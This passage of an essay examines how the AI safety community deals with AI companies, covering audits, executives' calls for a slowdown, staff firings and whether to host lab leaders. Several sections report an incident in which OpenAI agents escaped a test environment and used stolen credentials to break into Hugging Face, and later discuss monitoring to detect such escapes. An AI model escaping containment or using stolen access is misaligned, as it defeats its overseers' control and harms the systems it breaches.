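In another case, public criticism worked faster than friendly contact had. Anthropic and OpenAI had employed many safety-minded people for years, but both still asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Some of these agreements also banned people from mentioning that the agreement existed. OpenAI gave up the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. Anthropic followed that July, after a member of the AI safety community wrote publicly about its agreements.

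Ngo suggests that individuals publicly state the beliefs their decisions depend on, then either admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong or announce that their reasons have changed. For example, an Anthropic founder could have written in 2021 that the company made sense only as long as it stayed behind the frontier. Employees and donors would then have known when to ask for an explanation.

### What did METR get to see?

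The non-profit METR has had unusual access to company data. In November 2026 it published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, drawing on internal evidence the company had shown it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

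Personal ties best explain this access. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, according to Transformer, and a company is more likely to open its files to people it knows. Those ties are also a reason to doubt METR's independence, but METR used the access to contradict Anthropic, which had granted it, and outsiders learned something important that Anthropic had not told them.

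Anthropic also benefits, because an audit is good publicity for a company that says it puts safety first. Holdo and Bengtsson's argument applies here because METR's approval would be worth little if METR never criticised anyone.

The company still decided what the public could see. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate concern, but readers cannot judge whether it justified each redaction. A law could give auditors the same access without relying on the company's goodwill, much as the tobacco treaty's guidelines recommend for cigarette companies' data.

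OpenAI brought in METR in 2026 more because of an emergency than because of their existing contacts. In July the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The contacts made METR an obvious choice, but OpenAI would have had little reason to commission an investigation if nothing had gone wrong.

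### Why did lab executives start asking for a slowdown?

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists. The software developer Simon Willison names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. By August the statement had 1,324 signatures.

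The statement shows that worries once confined to a small community had spread widely inside the companies. Safety researchers had worked for years beside the engineers who signed, which probably helped. But many signatories may have held these views before they took their jobs, and the models had also become more alarming. The statement did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so an executive could sign it without changing anything at work.

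The companies were already under outside pressure. According to Fortune (2026), the government had recently used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Executives who expect regulation have reason to help design it, as the companies in USCAP did.

AI companies also have a commercial reason to favour a joint slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes executives' fear that no company could afford to slow down alone. A company that waits three months alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if everyone waits, each company roughly keeps its place and all face less risk. Someone who sincerely fears AI and someone who only wants to protect market share could therefore ask for the same rule.

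In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the idea. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its development of new models after the Hugging Face breach, a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. But the breach explains the pause better than years of contact with safety researchers do. OpenAI also released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

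Amodei made more specific proposals in November. He wanted laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

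Amodei has belonged to the AI safety community for more than a decade and was the lead author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety problems, so it would be odd to credit these proposals to the community's contact with him. The community's influence came earlier, when some of its members became executives. It is hard to judge how much good that influence did, because the same people had helped create the race they were now asking governments to slow.

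Sacks's charge is plausible but unproven. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But a compulsory wait would hurt a company most if its models were improving fastest. The best test is how Anthropic responds to an actual bill. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to weaken the enforcement provisions of an AI safety bill, then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supporters of regulation should look for private lobbying that contradicts Amodei's public position, as oil companies' trade associations contradicted the companies' membership of USCAP.

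### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. It suspected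 them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI may have been especially nervous about leaks because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak said a manager told him in person that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but Korbak said "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI would use the case to justify giving outside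 auditors less access.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may be telling the truth, or it may have enforced a genuine rule more strictly than usual because the three had become inconvenient. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

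Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case shows a weakness of inside influence. The company's link to its outside auditor ran through an employee it could quickly dismiss. Colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did wrong have good reason to be more careful about whom they talk to, whether or not OpenAI wanted that.

The evidence is better on whether executives listened to staff. In a letter to Altman on 29 October, twenty House Democrats cited The New York Times as reporting that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. After the breach, the company built new monitors and replayed the incident. The monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers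 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The replay benefited from hindsight, but it suggests that the employees were right to worry and that the company acted only after a public failure.

Once the employees' warnings became public, members of Congress could use them to ask OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause in place until it had independent oversight. Insiders may have more influence as witnesses than as advisers. If so, protecting them from dismissal would help the community more than another meeting with the chief executive.

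### The case for refusing

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. It stays independent of the AI companies and protests outside their offices. In its view, the companies' safety staff make a dangerous project look responsible and help it succeed. PauseAI also avoids the problem Ngo describes, because it wants nothing from the companies and so has little reason to flatter them.

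Ngo admires PauseAI's courage more than anything in the mainstream of the field, but he worries that the movement has not thought carefully enough about politics. A government-enforced pause could give a few people dangerous amounts of power. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objects that a pause would do more good later, when AI is closer to being dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now could use up people's willingness to pause. Ngo is sceptical of this kind of argument, partly because it resembles the reasoning people used to justify speeding up AI.

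The usual reply to PauseAI is that if everyone who cared about safety left, the companies would carry on with people who cared less. Suppose safety staff persuade a company to change two risky decisions a year, and their replacements would persuade it to change only one. If the safety staff all left, one more risky decision would go ahead each year. Leaving would still make sense if their research was speeding the company up enough, or if a mass departure would persuade a government to act. Nobody has good estimates of any of these effects.

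The argument came up again in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. Some members of the community thought he was giving up his freedom to criticise the company. Others thought it sensible for a few people to give up speaking publicly in return for an inside position while others stayed independent, a division of labour that many movements attempt.

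Christiano's position has more formal power than Karnofsky's seat had. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the foundation's safety committee has direct authority over the company's safety decisions, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can check that the committee keeps that authority. The attorneys general won these protections in 2025 as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. So if Christiano can restrain the company, part of the credit should go to officials who could have refused to allow the restructuring it needed.

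People who refuse to join an AI company often remain obscure. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a researcher from a small group called ACS wrote that its members had seen ways in early 2023 to make language models more capable and had chosen not to publish or pursue them. They got almost no credit for this, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The researcher added that Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, got people's attention partly because he had worked at OpenAI, so someone who had refused the job on principle would have had a much smaller audience.

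Leaving a company does not automatically bring attention either. Another company employee, Coxon, got a newspaper article about his resignation, which some people thought did more good than raising the same concerns with colleagues. But a commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* pointed out that Coxon had found a journalist before resigning and timed his exit to the story.

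Another commenter on Ngo's essay dismissed complaints about the cost of refusing. He said he could earn perhaps ten times as much by working on AI capabilities, but would rather not die. The ACS researcher replied that few people can keep turning down that much money for years, and that most slowly come to believe whatever makes the better-paid job seem acceptable. If that is right, a community that wants critics with no ties to the companies will have to pay them with money that doesn't come from the companies' shareholders.

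## Should an AI safety community host lab executives, and on what terms?

Most ties between AI companies and the AI safety community come from jobs, grants and friendships, which are hard to undo. Hosting is much easier to control, because organisers choose whom to invite each time and can attach conditions. A talk by Sam Altman in October 2025 led to a public argument about what those conditions should be.

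### The dispute over Lighthaven

Altman was a keynote speaker at the Progress Conference, a four-day meeting for people who want faster scientific and economic progress. The meeting was invitation-only and drew more than 350 people, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025*. The conference was not an AI safety event, and one attendee described the crowd's "fierce and generalized techno-optimism".

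But the conference took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone also runs LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety debate, and depends partly on donations from people who fear advanced AI. Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2025* (2025) lists two funders of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, among the early sponsors. A reader commented under the announcement, "Altman? Seriously??"

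On 2 November, Mikhail Samin, a past donor to Lightcone, published *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (Samin, 2025). He wrote that many of Lighthaven's funders explicitly did not want AI companies to benefit from the venue. According to Samin, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, had said that AI companies could hire it, perhaps at a higher price, even to recruit people to make AI more capable. Samin wrote that some of his friends regretted their donations when they heard this.

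Habryka replied that this was "technically true" but that everything depended on the size of the surcharge. He suggested charging three or four times the usual price, possibly more, and argued that at a high enough price the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. He also disputed much of the rest of the post, including its claim that Lightcone spends far more than it needs to run LessWrong. He said Lighthaven mostly pays for itself and takes only about a tenth of Lightcone's budget.

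Samin later retitled the post *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* and removed a phrase about Lightcone "giving platform" to people working on destroying the world, but he kept the complaint that Lightcone was willing to provide them with value. Habryka's surcharge was for hiring the venue to recruit. Altman spoke at someone else's conference, and OpenAI did not hire Lighthaven for his talk.

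Habryka also thought it was good to have people like Altman at such events, and hoped Lighthaven would make it easier for many people he considers harmful to talk with others. One commenter, who considered Altman dishonest, replied that inviting him was almost always bad because the audience would assume good faith. The commenter allowed a possible exception for negotiations where people were already suspicious. Simon Lermen, another past donor, welcomed the visit and thought some ties with OpenAI could be useful, though he did not expect anything to come of it.

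It is unclear what most donors think. Samin knew of two who were unhappy. Habryka was sure that almost all donors would accept a tiny benefit to an AI company in exchange for enough money for other good causes. He invited Samin to survey them, which would take little effort.

### The case for hosting

The argument for hosting depends on two claims: that conversation can change executives' decisions, and that hosts learn things they could not learn otherwise.

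Altman's appearance gives the first claim little support. *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) is the transcript of his on-stage interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. When Cowen argued that ordinary people would need help learning to use AI, Altman conceded, "Maybe I have a blind spot here," and promised to think about it more, but giving that help would bring OpenAI more customers.

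On safety, Cowen asked whether it should be legal to release an AI agent that nobody owned or could trace. Altman said that an agent able to copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts might need "some oversight". Cowen did not ask what OpenAI was doing to contain its own agents. Nine months later, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

A friendly interview is a poor test of what a more critical host could achieve. Executives may need many conversations before they change their minds, as the head of the Soviet delegation to Pugwash did in 1964, but this supports patient private talks more than a keynote. People who worry about AI have also been talking to lab executives for over a decade, and outside pressure often explains the companies' concessions better than those talks do.

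The case that hosts learn something is stronger. Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes The Curve, a conference also held at Lighthaven, as bringing together about 350 people, including lab leaders, safety activists, lobbyists and journalists. The conference favours small-group conversations over presentations, according to Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve*.

In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), several participants describe what they learned at the event. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, heard "dozens of concrete ideas" from company staff and others, and hoped to use them in the union's training and policy work. Sam Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, said the event helped policy people see what technologists see. The organisers asked for these enthusiastic reports, which do not cover what anyone did afterwards.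 Still, they describe more specific benefits than the audience seems to have gained from Altman's interview, which anyone could watch at home.

Companies learn from these events too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work at the time, realised at The Curve that Bay Area alignment researchers and the hard right had similar concerns and might form a coalition. Clark meant this as praise for the event, and nothing suggests that Anthropic misused the insight. But a company that wanted to defeat an AI bill would benefit from knowing which critics might join forces, and Philip Morris paid consultants for that kind of information.

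### The case against hosting

Critics worry that hosting gives companies legitimacy, softens criticism and helps them recruit.

Although about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT every week, by Altman's own count, a conference in Berkeley could still help him look respectable to outsiders his company may care more about, such as a young researcher choosing an employer or an official who wants to know whether safety experts trust it. In this case the conference probably did little for his reputation, because few people who watched the recording would have known who operated the building.

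Association with the safety community can also hurt a company's standing with the government. The blogger Zvi called Clark's 2025 speech at The Curve sincere and excellent (*AI #138 Part 2*). That October, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

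The worry about hospitality is plausible but untested, since most of the evidence on gifts comes from settings such as medicine. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* says the mood at The Curve "has a way of drawing you in", and describes a feeling that the real conversation about AI can happen only there. Someone who feels that way has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who invite them.

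On the other hand, Samin wrote a post attacking Lightcone about two weeks after Altman's talk, while attending a writing programme at Lighthaven, which shows that hospitality does not silence everyone. Readers heavily downvoted the post, but several objected to its personal accusations, so the votes are weak evidence about whether readers would tolerate criticism of AI companies.

Pressure to conform may already be strong without dinners with lab executives. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* blamed "social conformity and fear of social risk" for the lack of vocal opposition to working at the labs. If that is right, one dinner with an executive adds little to the pressure people already feel from friends and colleagues.

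Recruitment is the most concrete worry. A researcher with moral doubts about working at OpenAI might lose them after an hour with an executive who seems to share the researcher's fears. A job advertisement would rarely have that effect, so the worry remains even though anyone who attends an AI conference already knows how to apply. Some of the recruits would work on safety, and people disagree about whether that helps. The host can forbid recruitment without settling that disagreement, because nothing in the case for hosting requires it.

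### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Hosts also have to consider Kayser-Bril's charge that warnings about extinction serve the AI industry. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, published it in April 2026. If the charge is true, an AI safety event could be the best place for a company to give such warnings, because the audience wants to hear about extinction.

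The argument is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

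But the fear is much older than the AI Act. Shane Legg was giving talks about the dangers of AI before DeepMind existed. Executives could still have exploited a sincere fear once it became useful, but they did not invent it to avoid regulation in 2023.

Sacks also thinks the warnings are a commercial tactic, but he believes Anthropic uses them to get rules that suit it, whereas Kayser-Bril believes they keep strict rules away. In January 2026 Sacks called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" on the United States, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). If warnings turn the public and governments against AI, they are a risky way to sell it.

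Kayser-Bril is right that talk of the future can crowd out questions about the present, as happened in Altman's interview. Cowen asked how common it was for chatbots to encourage delusions. Altman called the problem "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing" and described the restrictions OpenAI had added. He then said he worried more that a model used by the whole world might accidentally take over by subtly persuading everyone.

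Altman may be right that this is the greater danger. But he had also mentioned "a few basis points" of people who were close to losing their grip on reality. A basis point is a hundredth of one percent. If he meant three basis points of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be 240,000 people. Cowen didn't ask how many people he meant, and moved on to his last question.

### How AI differs from tobacco, oil and nuclear weapons

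AI companies have technical knowledge that outsiders need. A health ministry can tax cigarettes without knowing how to make one, but outside researchers can hardly judge how well a company monitors its agents without seeing its models or its logs. The lesson from tobacco control that a movement can manage without the industry therefore applies less well to AI. But a company can still cooperate while withholding what it knows, as tobacco companies did with low-tar cigarettes.

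Some people in the industry openly share the community's fear, including the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". This weakens the case for copying Article 5.3, which assumes that the industry's interests and the public's cannot be reconciled. The experience with oil companies is still relevant, though, because BP could want a climate law and still leave the coalition when the terms became too expensive.

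Many critics of AI companies have friends or jobs there, so a ban on contact would be far harder to keep than it was in tobacco control. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* (EAs are effective altruists, who often work on AI safety) argues against ostracising people who work at the companies, because nobody knows which safety strategy will succeed. A reply called this a bad norm, because career choices matter a lot.

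These friendships also weaken the main argument for copying Pugwash, whose members had few other ways to reach each other. Altman can hear the arguments about AI risk from his own employees, so another conversation would add less.

Finally, most of the community wants AI made safe, not abolished. A cigarette company cannot make a safe cigarette, and an oil company cannot stop selling oil and remain the same business, but an AI company could, at least in principle, give the community most of what it wants. The lesson from tobacco and oil that companies will never agree to what matters most therefore applies less to AI. This argument is much weaker for people who want a long halt, or who think no known method can make superhuman AI safe.

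These differences justify more contact with AI companies than tobacco control allows with cigarette makers, but they are better reasons to meet a company's researchers than to give its chief executive a keynote.

### Terms a host can set

| Term | What it guards against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsorship | Dependence on the company's money | Gifts from its staff and investors |
| No recruiting | The company hiring away the host's audience | Conversations over coffee |
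| Recorded sessions | Promises that nobody can check later | Whatever people say off stage |
| Unscreened questions | Organisers protecting their guest | Evasive answers |
| A critic on the same stage | A one-sided account, and pressure to agree with it | A critic who wants to be invited back |
| Published invitation rules | Organisers quietly leaving out critics | Rules too vague to test |
| A surcharge | The company benefiting cheaply | Harm that money cannot make up for |
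| No role in setting the programme | The company choosing the subject | Organisers who guess what it would like |

The evidence is strongest for refusing sponsorship, because money has the clearest link to changed judgement. Putting a critic on stage should also help, since a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. Recording the event takes little money or effort.

The Progress Conference met some of these terms. The organisers let anyone apply for an invitation, but said only that they wanted "a high bar on participant relevance & engagement", which is too vague to explain to a critic why they were rejected. They arranged to record most of the main sessions. The transcript of Altman's session shows no critic on stage and no audience questions.

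The surcharge is the hardest term to get right. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* announced the venue with a rough price of $100 to $250 per person per day. At $200, a one-day recruiting event for 100 people would cost $20,000, or $80,000 if the venue charged four times as much. Suppose the company expected to hire two engineers and valued each hire at $100,000 more than it would cost. It would gain $200,000 from the hires, so it would still pay the surcharge. The venue would have to charge more than ten times its usual price to deter the company.

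A commenter on Samin's post also argued that a lab willing to pay must believe it benefits. The better defence of a surcharge is that the host can use the money to do more good than the event does harm. Donors can reasonably disagree about that, so the host should ask them before taking a booking.

A large surcharge can also defeat the purpose of refusing sponsorship. Habryka thought one payment might cover a large part of Lightcone's operating costs for many months. A host that relied on such payments would have the same reason to please the company as one that took its donations.

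Executives have plenty of other invitations, so some will refuse strict terms. The host then loses a talk that people can probably hear elsewhere. The host should publish the same terms for every company in advance, or it will be tempted to relax them for the most famous guest.

### Three invented events

**A sponsored keynote dinner.** An AI safety charity's annual conference costs $400,000. An AI company offers $100,000 of that, and the company's chief executive will speak to 200 guests after dinner. Sponsorship on this scale is ordinary. Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* offered packages from $5,000 to $150,000. Companies could sponsor keynotes, and the benefits included reception tickets.

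The charity should decline. A quarter of its budget would depend on a company it is supposed to scrutinise. Few guests will ask hostile questions at dinner, and the company's staff could recruit all evening. Charging the company more would only increase the dependence. The charity could replace the money by charging each guest another $500, or hold a cheaper conference.

If the charity still wants a dinner, it could borrow some habits from journalists. Ten reporters, including one from the technology newsletter Platformer, had dinner with Altman and other OpenAI executives. The meal was on the record, apart from some remarks over dessert, and the executives answered almost every question. Ten reporters asking questions are a much better audience for this purpose than 200 guests listening to a speech. The Platformer reporter normally pays for such meals but found that awkward here, and gave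 $200 to a press freedom charity instead.

**A recorded debate.** The same charity invites the executive to debate a critic on whether outside auditors should be able to publish their findings without the company's approval. Anyone can register, and a lottery decides who gets the 300 seats. The charity chooses the subject, takes no money from the company and bans recruiting. Half the time goes to unscreened questions, the critic can follow up on any answer, and the charity publishes the full video.

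This event is worth holding because it can put the executive's position on record, though it will probably not reveal any secrets. The charity should ask for one specific commitment with a deadline, such as letting a named auditor publish a report by June, and then announce in June whether the company kept it.

The main risk is that the executive performs better than the critic and wins over the audience with a weak argument. The charity should therefore choose a critic who knows the company's record and has debated before, not simply the best-known one. It could also let someone else host. When Clark lectured at the University of Oxford in May 2026, someone handed out Pause AI leaflets at the door, according to *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026). Campaigners can challenge an executive in public this way without hosting the event, though handing out leaflets doesn't let them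 press the executive on an answer.

In a **closed technical meeting**, six company engineers and six outside researchers might spend a day on how to detect an AI agent that is trying to escape from a test environment. An audience would not help, and recording would be a mistake because the engineers would say less and a video might help someone defeat the monitoring.

The group can still publish who attended, who paid, what was on the agenda and which findings it can safely share. Each side should pay its own costs. The outsiders should set at least half the agenda and refuse any agreement that stops them from criticising the company afterwards. Some outsiders should have no job prospects, grants or close friends at the company, because nobody outside the room can check whether they asked hard questions.

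This meeting could be the most useful of the three, but only if the engineers know something that the company has not published and are free to discuss it. The chief executive probably doesn't need to attend. The engineers need written permission stating what they may share, especially after the dispute over how OpenAI's technical contact communicated with METR. If the company refuses to give it, the researchers should expect to hear little that isn't in its published reports and can skip the meeting.
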